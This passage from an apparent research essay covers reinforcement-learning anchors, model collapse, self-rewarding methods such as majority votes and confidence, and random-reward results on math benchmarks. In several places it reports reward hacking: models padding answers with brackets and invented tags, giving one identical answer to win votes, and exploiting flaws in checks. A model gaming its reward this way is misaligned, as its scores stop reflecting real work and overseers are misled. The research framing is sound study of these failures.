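A language model's frozen reference policy stays the same however often the model repeats an action. But in policy compression, an action that becomes more frequent for any reason also becomes more likely in all other situations. If the low tone in the example came up on 90% of trials instead of 80%, the best policy would press the left lever every time, even after high tones. With a fixed reference, the response to high tones would not change.

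Lai and Gershman's model keeps track of its own behavior with the rule

P(a) ← P(a) + α(π(a | s) − P(a))

This is almost the same as the habit rule, and neither has a reward term. But it uses the policy's probability for an action rather than the action taken, so a chance run of one action has no direct effect on it. It also keeps a single average for all situations, whereas the habit rule keeps one for each. The mouse data fit separate averages better. Greenstreet and colleagues found that tail dopamine rose when a familiar movement followed an unfamiliar sound. An average that ignored the sound would have predicted the movement just as well as before, so it would not explain the rise.

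Machine learning uses moving anchors too. *Entropic Regularization of Markov Decision Processes* (Belousov and Peters, 2019) describes methods that penalize each new policy for its distance from the current one. This keeps each step small, because data collected under one policy become a poor guide once behavior has changed a lot. Since the anchor moves with the policy, the penalty limits how fast the policy changes without fixing where it ends up.

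With β = 1 and a fixed reference, the green bin's probability stops at 0.23. If the developer instead copies the current policy into the reference after each round of training, the probability rises to 0.23, 0.45, 0.69 and 0.86 over four rounds. Four rounds at β = 1 end exactly where one round at β = 0.25 does. In Bayesian terms, this is equivalent to updating on the same evidence four times. If the two bins earn equal rewards, the green bin's probability stays at 0.1 through every round, so updating the reference does not by itself strengthen the old action.

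A moving anchor can preserve behavior learned from earlier rewards, whereas a fixed reference can preserve the behavior the policy started with. Suppose that after those four rounds the blue bin starts earning 1 more than the green one. With the original reference and β = 1, the best policy chooses green with probability 0.04, whatever the policy did in between. With the moving anchor, one round only lowers that probability from 0.86 to 0.69. The longer the old reward was in force, the more rounds it takes to undo its effect, as with the agent that kept pressing its lever.

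### Why some developers drop the anchor

Many recent methods for training reasoning models use little or no KL penalty. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu et al., 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 used a β of only 0.001. With a penalty that small, a behavior that starts at a probability of one in a million needs a reward advantage of just 0.014 to reach 50% in the ideal case, though this figure is rough because GRPO rescales rewards. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, has no KL penalty at all. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) reports that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo also left it out for tasks that a program can check, so that the model could move further from its starting point, while Kimi's developers kept it for stability.

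Ackermann and colleagues measured the penalty's drawbacks and benefits. They trained small Qwen models on grade-school math with two kinds of reward. One came from a program that checked the answer and its format. The other came from a language model that was given the correct answer and scored each reply from 1 to 5, but was easy to exploit. The table gives the trained models' true accuracy on new problems.

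| Model size and reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, checking program | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, checking program | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, language model judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, language model judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the checking program, the smaller model did about eight points worse with the penalty, and the larger one changed little. With the judge, the penalty kept the larger model from collapsing. Policies trained with the judge but without the penalty learned to add piles of brackets and invented formatting tags, which raised their scores but not their accuracy. These are small models, and only the 0.5-billion-parameter results are averages over several runs, but it makes sense that old behavior is worth protecting when the reward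 is likely to be wrong.

The KL penalty may not be the best protection, though. Ackermann and colleagues also tried gradient regularization, which steers training away from policies whose reward changes sharply when their parameters change slightly. They argue that the reward is often inaccurate at these sharp peaks. Gradient regularization did better than the KL penalty in all four settings, and the larger model scored 67.8% with it under the judge. It also does not require the policy to stay near its starting point.

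Resetting the reference is a compromise. On a summarization task, it raised the share of summaries that beat a human-written one from 62.2% to 78.1% for one model, but barely changed it for another. Ackermann and colleagues derived that, in theory, a smaller β with a fixed reference should have the same effect, yet no fixed β they tried matched the resets. The formula describes the best possible policy, which real training can miss, so the result also depends on the path training takes.

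### What remains of the start without a penalty

A policy's past behavior still shapes it when the KL penalty is removed. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyzes a simplified model that first picks a strategy and then an answer. Without the penalty, the policy collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. Geodesic found the same head start in its simulations.

Suppose three strategies work equally well and start with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, while strategies that fail make up the rest. Without a penalty, the first one takes over. With a very small penalty, the formula removes the failing strategies and keeps the ratios among the others, giving 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. The penalty entrenches old behavior when something better is available, but here it stops the most likely strategy from crowding out equally good alternatives.

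The unpenalized policy also stays fairly close to its start in one respect, because training ends at the closest single-strategy policy that works. A policy that uses a single strategy diverges from the starting policy by −ln p, where p is that strategy's starting probability. This divergence is 0.92 for the most likely strategy and 2.3 for the least likely. The result comes from an idealized model and does not establish how far real language models move.

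Training recipes without a KL penalty often still limit how far each update moves the policy from its most recent version. GRPO and DAPO both use clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion. If the limit is 20%, a token that starts at a probability of 0.001 needs about 35 rounds to reach 0.5, however much reward it earns. DAPO sets a higher limit on increases so that the probability of rare tokens can rise faster.

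### When the penalty fails to protect

A KL penalty strong enough to prevent damage can also be so strong that it prevents learning. Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen math model with DAPO until its accuracy on a set of competition problems peaked. When they continued training, the training reward kept rising but accuracy on those problems fell. The model was overfitting, or learning patterns that worked only on the training problems. The reward was not flawed, since it checked for correct answers in both cases.

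The researchers then restarted from the best checkpoint and used it as the reference. Penalties with β up to 0.1 only delayed the decline. A β of 1 prevented it, but the model also stopped improving. With the original base model as the reference, performance quickly got worse.

They blame the direction in which the penalty measures divergence. Suppose a reference uses two solution methods equally often, and training shifts the policy to using one of them 99.9% of the time. The usual penalty measures a divergence of 0.69, which would barely increase if the policy abandoned the other method. Measured in the opposite direction, the divergence is 2.76 and grows without limit as the second method disappears. The usual penalty therefore works well to discourage behavior that the reference would rarely produce, but does little to preserve everything that the reference could do.

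An explicit KL penalty may also fail to help when the reward is flawed. *Conditioning Predictive Models* cites experiments in which the penalty let a policy earn more of the measured reward at the same distance from its starting point, but no more of the true reward.

The formula helps explain why. Suppose a trick that fools the reward network starts at a probability of 0.01 and scores 1 point higher than honest replies. With β = 0.1, the best policy uses the trick 99.6% of the time. With β = 1, it uses the trick only 2.7% of the time, but it would also use a real improvement with the same score and starting probability only 2.7% of the time. This is because the penalty depends only on how likely a behavior was under the reference policy, not on whether the behavior was good. If the reference policy already mentions goblins too often, the penalty discourages the new policy from stopping.

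Some newer methods therefore anchor the policy only to the behavior worth keeping. Huang and colleagues add one correct reply from the reference model to every group of training samples and adjust the training objective to match, which prevented the decline in accuracy and allowed further gains. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two policies only on their correct answers, so the policy can abandon the reference's mistakes without a penalty. Both methods need a reliable way to recognize a correct answer, which a trainer with a flawed reward lacks.

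## What happens when a model is trained on its own outputs

When a language model is trained on its own replies, training resembles the habit rule because it strengthens what the model has just done. Training on all of the replies has no average effect on the model's behavior, but training on a selection shifts behavior toward whatever the selection favors, such as correct, common or confident answers.

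### Copying every output

Suppose a policy chooses action A with probability 0.6 and action B with probability 0.4. The training program samples one action and trains the policy to imitate it. Like any behavior cloning, this amounts to a policy gradient update with the reward fixed at 1 and no baseline.

With a softmax policy, sampling A raises A's logit by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 per unit step, and sampling B lowers it by 0.6. The average change is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. The same holds for any policy and any number of actions:

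Σ π(a) × ∇log π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = ∇ Σ π(a) = ∇1 = 0

The first step holds because the gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π. The last step holds because probabilities add up to 1 for any parameters. This identity is also why subtracting a constant baseline doesn't change the average policy gradient, since any constant times zero is zero.

A frequent action gets more updates than a rare one, but each update is smaller, and the two effects cancel. Repetition therefore doesn't push the policy in any particular direction on average, but each update still changes it, so the policy drifts at random.

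The simulated rats that relied on habit alone drifted in the same way, and the speed of the drift can be calculated from the habit rule. If H is the strength of the habit, the product H(1 − H) measures how much variety is left. It is 0.25 when H is 0.5, and zero when the controller always does the same thing. One update gives H a variance of α²H(1 − H), so on average the product is multiplied by 1 − α². With α = 0.1, it loses 1% per step and halves in about 69 steps. With α = 0.01, halving takes about 6,900 steps. Because the average of H across runs stays constant, a controller that starts with H = 0.6 for one action ends up fixed on that action in 60% of runs and on the other action in 40%.

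A softmax network follows this only approximately. With one logit per action, each action's logit, rather than its probability, stays constant on average. Updates also become very small when one action's probability is close to 1, so the policy can stay with that action for a long time and still leave it later. In a large network, training on a reply to one prompt also changes the replies to other prompts.

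OpenAI suggested that fine-tuning on the model's own replies could have reinforced its habit of mentioning goblins. If those replies had been an unfiltered sample from the same model on the same prompts, training on them would have left the expected rate of goblin mentions about the same. A steady increase would also require something else, such as a filter that favored replies with creature words, or replies taken from a setting where goblins were already common.

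### Model collapse

Researchers use the term "model collapse" for the large-scale version of this loss of variety. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) analyzed a chain of models, each trained only on the previous model's outputs. In their simplest case, every model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training sample. The chain must then end with a model that always produces the same output, and the chance of ending on a particular output equals its share of the original data. The habit controller that starts at 0.6 behaves the same way.

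The speed can also match, since variety falls by 1% per generation when each generation learns from 100 samples, and by 1% per step when α = 0.1. Rare outputs usually disappear first. An output with a 1% share has about a 37% chance of being missing from the 100 samples, and once it is missing, no later model in the chain can relearn it.

Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on real text, then trained each later generation on text from the one before. The models became worse at predicting real text, but only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data. Those models trained for ten epochs instead of five, so the original data may not explain the whole difference. Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, and some that it would never have produced.

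The experiment tested more than drift, because the models generated text by beam search, which looks for high-probability continuations instead of sampling at random. Beam search therefore favors common text, so the average change is no longer zero. Consistent with this, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) reports that models degraded faster when they generated text at a low temperature, a setting that also favors likely words.

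One study's main finding was that collapse depends on whether the old data are kept. The researchers trained series of small language models on short children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, prediction error rose. When the new stories were added to the old ones, error stayed level or fell. The larger dataset did not fully explain this difference, because models trained on equally large sets of purely generated stories still got worse, though more slowly. The researchers also proved that error stays below a fixed limit in a simplified linear model if data accumulate. Accumulation helped less with a model that generated faces, where it slowed the decline but the faces still lost details such as glasses.

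Real data helps because it moves the habit, on average, toward the data. Suppose 10% of the actions a habit controller copies come from a fixed record in which action A has a share of 0.6. The average change in H is then 0.1 × α × (0.6 − H) instead of zero, so H tends to return toward 0.6 when it drifts away.

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, calculated how much real data is enough to avoid collapse when the training process can't tell it apart from generated data. They model training as repeatedly fitting a bell curve to all the data accumulated so far. With any fixed share of fresh real data, however small, the estimate eventually converges to the true curve. The share can even fall toward zero if it does so slowly enough. With batches of equal size, their condition allows the share in round t to fall in proportion to 1/ln t, but not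 1/√t. With no fresh real data, the estimate never fully recovers, although the expected squared error of the estimated mean stays within twice its initial value.

Convergence can take a long time, however. Once generated data makes up more than half of each batch, the estimate of the mean converges more slowly, and the rate approaches zero as the share of real data does. Language models are also much more complicated than bell curves, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a theoretical result in which collapse persists despite mixing real and generated data.

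### Copying only some outputs

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and the training program keeps every correct answer but throws away half the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 40 correct and 30 wrong remain. A model that reproduces this mixture is right 57% of the time. Two more rounds bring its accuracy to 73% and then 84%, because the filter doubles the odds of a correct answer each time.

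Wrong answers become rarer in this procedure only because correct answers take up more of the training data, since no update directly targets wrong answers. In policy gradient terms, a kept answer has a reward of 1 and a discarded one has a reward of 0, with no baseline. The copying step is the same as it is without filtering, so all the information about correctness comes from the filter.

In STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), an example of filtered self-training, a model writes out its reasoning on a set of problems and then trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Expert iteration is a broader family of methods that use search or selection to find better outputs than the policy usually produces, train the policy to imitate them, and repeat.

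A filter can't keep a correct answer that the model never produces. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes STaR's partial solution. When the model can't solve a problem, it receives the answer and writes a plausible chain of reasoning toward it, which becomes training data. That reasoning may be wrong even though the final answer is right.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyzed a loop in which people choose one of K outputs and the next model trains on their choices. They assume the chance of choosing an output is proportional to exp(r), where r is its reward, or how much people like it. The average of exp(r) rises in every round as long as the rewards vary, and in the end only outputs with the highest available reward remain. The guaranteed gain contains the factor (K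 − 1)/K, which is zero when K is 1, the case where the next model trains on unfiltered outputs.

When K is very large, one round multiplies each output's probability by exp(r) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After t rounds, this produces the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1/t, as do t rounds of reinforcement learning with a moving anchor and β = 1.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. Ferbach and colleagues' more specific result is that variety in reward vanishes in their fully synthetic loop, but the outputs improve by the standard of whoever selects them. Mixing in real data keeps the model within a limited distance of its starting point while still raising the average reward. In experiments with images, the loop also amplified biases in the reward that guided the selection.

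### Letting the model vote

A correctness filter needs someone or something to identify correct answers. Many recent methods use a majority vote instead. The model answers the same question several times, and the training program rewards the most common answer.

Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4. In a majority vote among three samples, the first answer wins if it appears at least twice. This happens about 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4), whether or not the answer is correct.

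The table shows the average probability of a correct answer if the model trains only on the outputs each method keeps and if it reproduces their frequencies exactly.

| What the model copies | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every output | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| All correct outputs and half of the wrong ones | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| The winner of each three-sample vote | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
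| The winner of each three-sample vote | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

With repetition alone, random drift gives an answer that starts at a probability of 0.4 a 40% chance of taking over. Voting lowers that answer's probability on average, and with many samples per vote the answer almost always loses. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proposition that training on majority votes drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not it is correct. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, assuming that the majority answer stays the same and every update makes it more likely.

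Voting can work very well at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen math model using votes among 32 of its own answers to each question. With two sets of training problems, its peak accuracy on new problems roughly matched that of a model trained with the correct answers. With a third, harder set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final accuracy reached with correct answers, and then collapsed.

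After the collapse, the model wrote almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. The reward encouraged this because a model that always gives the same answer wins every vote. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model that reasoned correctly and then gave "0" as its final answer to agree with the consensus.

If we score the unwanted behavior with the reward used in training, this collapse counts as the result of a badly chosen reward, because the policy follows that reward almost perfectly. But the reward depends on how often the policy already gives each answer, so following it also entrenches past behavior. The distinction between drift and a badly chosen reward is therefore less useful when the policy's own habits determine the reward.

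### Why wrong votes can still help

Training a model on its own wrong answers can sometimes help it, which would be surprising if training only amplified existing preferences. He et al. trained a small Qwen model on 25 math problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence instead of votes. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. But when they trained it separately on six problems where the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong, it learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong.

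*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains how wrong labels can do little harm when a model is trained on its own outputs. Training usually combines many questions in one update to shared parameters. At ordinary batch sizes, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore has little effect on the model's output for its own question, and errors on different questions tend to cancel if they push the parameters in unrelated directions.

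The researchers used the same replies to compare updates based on majority votes with updates based on correct answers. Across five models, the two average updates pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error. In one model's first training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but a first-order estimate found that the combined update still made the correct answer more likely on 82% of them.

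Whether errors share a direction matters more than how many there are. When Wilson and colleagues flipped 20% of the correct labels at random, the average update kept its direction. When they instead flipped 20% by a rule based on reply length, the cosine between the new update and the correct one fell to 0.29 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). When they flipped 31% this way, the cosine was slightly negative.

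This also helps explain why collapse can be sudden. When a model answers "0" to every question, its errors are as widely shared as possible, so they reinforce each other instead of canceling.

The final models can still differ even when each update matches. Wilson and colleagues measured how often the majority of 64 answers was correct on a standard set of math problems. After 20 steps, this had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% when the model was trained on votes, and to 84.5% when it was trained on correct answers. The errors left by successive updates also accumulated slightly faster than random ones would. The runs were too short to include the kind of collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw.

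### Rewarding confidence

Other methods reward the model for being confident. One common measure of confidence is entropy, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on a few possible next tokens. Another is self-certainty, which is how far the model's predictions are from giving every token the same probability.

Rewarding a model's confidence gives training a direction, much as voting does. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and its reward is the logarithm of the chosen action's probability. The rewards are −0.51 and −0.92, with an average of −0.67 under the policy. The more likely action earns more than average, so an exact gradient step with a learning rate of 1 raises its logit by about 0.1. If both actions earned a fixed reward of 1, the logit would not change.

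*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that rewarding a model only for low entropy can improve its reasoning. But in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), an entropy reward soon led a small Qwen model to repeat a single character whatever the prompt. A self-certainty reward improved the same model without this failure. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* found that with longer training, self-certainty also failed, collapsing after about 200 steps even in a model specialized for math. That model was the only one tested that remained stable with majority voting.

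Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) saw the same rise and fall when they trained a small model to program (*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*). With an entropy reward, the model's score on a coding benchmark peaked at 16.6% after 30 steps. With a self-certainty reward, the score fell to 9.3% by step 200. With real software tests, it reached 15.4% after 100 steps and was still improving. Starting with self-certainty and then switching to real tests gave no significant advantage over using the tests from the beginning.

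Under the four confidence rewards, the outputs also shrank from an average of about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 by step 100, while the average with real tests was still about 5,300. The models trained on confidence rewards wrote less of the reasoning that hard problems need and repeated themselves more.

How a model fails depends partly on the reward formula. A reward equal to the probability of the whole reply favors short replies, because each extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token reply has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token reply only 0.00003. Averaging over tokens removes this bias, but He and colleagues found that averaged entropy rewards encouraged repetition instead. All four rewards that Jin and colleagues tested used averages, yet the replies still got shorter.

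A model's confidence is useful only as far as it correlates with correctness. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that lowering entropy is not enough by itself to improve performance.

### What prevents collapse

The simplest protection is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy on different tests peaked at nearly the same step, so a small set of questions with known answers was enough to choose when to stop. Training on the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse. The researchers could identify those problems without knowing the answers by choosing the ones where the model's answers were most consistent.

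Accuracy is less likely to collapse when the training set is small. He and colleagues trained a model for 600 steps on majority votes among its own answers, using problem sets of different sizes. Accuracy remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They think that with a small set, the model learns answers to individual problems without changing its general behavior. Shafayat and colleagues offer a related explanation. They suggest that a question produces no more updates once the model answers it the same way every time, while a large set keeps supplying new questions on which the model can become more consistent.

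In one test, He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which the majority answer was almost always wrong. The model still improved on other problems, which is consistent with Wilson and colleagues' account. But on a larger set of about 17,000 problems, even the most stable settings that He and colleagues found only delayed collapse until around step 1,000.

Another option is to take the labels from an older copy of the model, a form of self-distillation. Shafayat and colleagues collected votes from the original model once and kept those labels throughout training. This was much more stable than updating the votes, and accuracy was similar. Fixed labels prevent a feedback loop because giving the same answer more often no longer changes which answer earns the reward. However, Wilson and colleagues found that although labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as current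 votes, training on them captured far less of the update that correct answers would have produced.

*Co-rewarding* makes the vote harder to exploit by comparing answers to the original question with answers to a rephrased version. Its training remained stable where three simpler self-rewarding methods collapsed. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), it also uses a slowly updated teacher, a compromise between fixed labels and constantly changing ones.

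A more lasting solution is to train the model on tasks where judging an answer is easier than writing one. He and colleagues trained models on puzzles that involve combining given numbers to reach a target. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one takes only arithmetic. Having the models check their own solutions worked much better than rewarding confidence. Around step 200, the policy began to exploit mistakes in the checking, but the accuracy of the reward then recovered.

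The same idea can work where no exact check exists. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) showed that a model could choose better stories from its own samples than it wrote on average. They then used a frozen copy of the model to compare stories in pairs while the main model trained. Every 100 steps, they added a new criterion so that the main model couldn't keep exploiting the old ones. The main model continued to improve beyond 1,000 steps, and human readers preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. With a fixed rubric, the model improved less and leveled off early.

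### Filters and the selectors behind habits

A habit system needs another process to guide the actions it copies, and the filter has a similar role in self-training.

Habit models and filtered training differ mainly in when selection happens. In the habit models, another controller influences the choice before the animal acts, and the habit rule then copies the action even if it was a mistake. A habit that copies a controller with 80% accuracy is therefore no more accurate than the controller. A filter removes mistakes after the action and before the copying step, so a model can become more accurate than the policy that produced its training data, as in the rise from 40% to 84%.

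Habits can also become more accurate than their selector, depending on how the two combine. If the final choice is a weighted average of the habit and the selector, H still settles at the selector's 80%. Suppose instead that past behavior acts as a prior and the selector doubles the habit's odds of choosing the correct lever. If the habit fully absorbs the resulting choices before the next round, accuracy rises from 0.40 to 0.57, 0.73 and 0.84, exactly as it does with the filter.

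The selector can also be part of the same brain or model. A mouse's value-based controller is part of the mouse, and the judge used by Motwani and colleagues began as a copy of the policy. Both add information that the policy's output frequencies don't contain, such as whether water arrived or which of two stories is better. A majority vote compares only how often the policy gives each answer, which is close to choosing what to repeat by habit.

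## What training does when the reward carries no information

A majority vote carries some information about a reply because it depends on the reply's answer, but a coin toss carries none. Rewarding a language model at random is therefore the closest AI test of learning without outcomes. If reward alone determined what the model learns, its behavior should stay the same on average. If training strengthened replies just because the model wrote them, its usual behavior should become more common. The researchers who ran these experiments mostly studied how models learn mathematics and do not compare the results with habits.

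Theory predicts that the policy learns nothing. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of unreliable graders, describes a result that applies when a grader's mistakes are random. The speed of learning is proportional to 1 minus the chance of rewarding a wrong answer minus the chance of rejecting a right one. If a grader makes each mistake 10% of the time, the policy learns at 80% of the speed it would have with a perfect grader. A grader that flips a fair coin makes each mistake half the time, so the speed is zero and the policy should only drift at random.

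### Why a bonus for every answer does nothing

Most of these experiments use GRPO. Besides subtracting the group's average reward, its standard version divides by the standard deviation:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two answers out of four get a reward of 1 and the other two get 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for the rewarded answers and −1 for the others. If only one answer gets a reward of 1, its advantage is 1.73 and the other three have advantages of −0.58 each.

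If the training program adds a bonus of 1 to every answer's reward, the mean also rises by 1 and the standard deviation stays the same, so no advantage changes. GRPO therefore lacks the simplest form of value-free strengthening, a fixed bonus for whatever the model just did. Training a policy to copy every output it samples makes it change at random, but GRPO with identical rewards and no KL penalty leaves the policy unchanged.

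Rewarding answers by coin toss still changes the policy, because some answers in a group are rewarded and others are not. But the reward doesn't depend on what an answer contains. If ten of 16 answers contain computer code, on average five of them are rewarded and five are not, and their effects cancel. The same is true of correct answers. If a model is usually right, most of the rewarded answers will be right, but so will most of the unrewarded ones.

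### A model that improved on coin tosses

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) nevertheless found large gains. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized for mathematics, for 300 steps with 16 answers per question and no KL penalty. They tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems, where it had scored 49.4% before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
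|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the original model favored | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Random rewards given with probability 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.001 all eventually produced gains of 15 to 20 points, while a probability of zero changed nothing. At 0.001, only about 1.6% of groups contain a reward, so the model improved even though very few groups could cause an update.

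The researchers looked for behavior that had become more common during training. Before training, 65% of the model's answers contained Python code, although the model could not run code and wrote the supposed output itself. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training with rewards decided by coin toss raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised the overall score to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the gain.

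The link between code and accuracy is causal. Making the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%, while the same sentence lowered a Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. But code doesn't fully explain the improvement from training, because the model improved just as much on MATH-500 when Shao and colleagues rewarded the favored wrong answers only if they contained no Python. They suggest that training can also bring out other useful behavior, such as less repetition.

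Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Most of them never wrote code for these problems. One OLMo model wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those answers were correct, compared with 40% of its answers without code. These results fit the idea that random rewards amplify what a model already tends to do, which would raise its score only when that tendency helps. They don't show why random rewards would have this effect.

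### Clipping and likely outputs

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which limits how far GRPO moves the policy when it makes several updates from one batch of answers. With a limit of 20%, winning answers stop raising a token's probability once it has risen by more than 20%, and losing answers stop lowering it once it has fallen by more than that.

With random rewards, upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel as long as the probability stays within the clipping limits. Above the upper limit, only the downward pushes remain, and below the lower limit, only the upward ones do. Clipping therefore pulls the token back toward its old probability.

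For very likely tokens, this pull works in only one direction. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to exceed 1.02 to pass the upper limit, which is impossible, so clipping can only push its probability up. A token with a probability of 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024 and can easily pass either. Shao and colleagues argue that likely tokens therefore become more likely, as do the model's usual ways of reasoning.

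Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy*, analyzed the upper and lower clipping limits separately. Under random rewards, the part of the update that clipping doesn't affect leaves policy entropy unchanged on average, to a first approximation. The upper limit makes outputs less varied, and the lower limit makes them more varied. This depends on pretrained language models putting most of their probability on a few tokens, so it may not hold for other policies.

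The closest parallel to a habit comes from a much simpler experiment. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used GRPO to train a policy to choose between two options with the same expected reward, and the policy drifted toward whichever option was more likely at the start. Plain policy gradient did not cause this drift, and the habit rule alone does not cause it on average. In this case, GRPO favored past behavior more consistently than repetition alone would.

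The evidence from language models is less consistent. Oertell and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 math models on random rewards. Accuracy stayed flat with two methods that do not clip, while GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways and found no reliable gain in accuracy on average. The share of answers with code also stopped rising steadily. But when they switched clipping off directly, the results varied widely and some runs still reached high accuracy. The other two ways gave steadier results but involved an eighth as many updates, so those models had less opportunity to change.

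Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment and found nearly the opposite. Their runs without clipping often improved, while runs with clipping could get worse. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that its contribution to an update was at least 17 times smaller than the rest. They conclude that this contribution is too small to teach the model anything.

The small size of clipping effects does not by itself rule them out, because the rest of the update has no consistent direction under random rewards. Over n updates, random pushes add up roughly in proportion to √n and consistent ones in proportion to n. A perfectly consistent push 17 times smaller than the random ones would catch up after about 17², or 289, updates. Real clipping effects are not perfectly consistent, so they would take longer.

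The improvement in unclipped runs is a stronger objection. Chen and colleagues also found that policy entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, and that accuracy could improve in either case. Clipping therefore explains the drop in output variety better than it explains the rise in scores.

### Leaked test questions

Qwen's developers pretrained it on a vast amount of web text, which may have included the MATH-500 test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models only the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. A Llama model completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

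Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in Qwen's training data. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. They conclude that random rewards had helped the model recall answers it had memorized.

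Results on a competition for high-school students support the same conclusion. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen's score on the 2024 problems by 10.2 points. On the 2025 problems, which appeared after the model's training data ended, rewards not based on correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each set has only 30 problems, so small differences mean little.

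Leakage clearly makes MATH-500 a poor test of whether Qwen has learned to reason better, but it may not explain the whole effect. The fresh problems were long calculations, a different kind of problem from those in MATH-500, so a way of reasoning that helps on one may not help on the other. Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen stays accurate when the numbers in familiar problems change, which it could not do from memorized answers alone. But it stops using code when the problems have a different story, so it may have memorized a type of solution.

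Chen and colleagues offer as evidence against leakage a Llama model that improved when trained with random rewards. This evidence is weak because, as they acknowledge, both its base model and its teacher model show signs that MATH-500 was in their training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) instead traces the gains to memorization in particular layers of the network, but it assumes part of its conclusion by treating any question that the model got right only after training as leaked.

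### A starting score that was too low

Part of the gain may come from testing the untrained model badly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with scores from the models' developers and from standardized tests. Most of the papers' starting scores were much lower, and some of the trained models scored lower than a properly tested untrained one. On this account, training mainly taught the models to handle the test's format, which a better prompt could have done without training.

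Shao and colleagues' own data support this. When they placed meaningless Latin filler before each question, the untrained model's score rose from 49.4% to 68.8%, close to the 70.8% it reached after random-reward training with the usual prompt. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's apparent gains only raised its score to what the untrained model got without its standard chat formatting.

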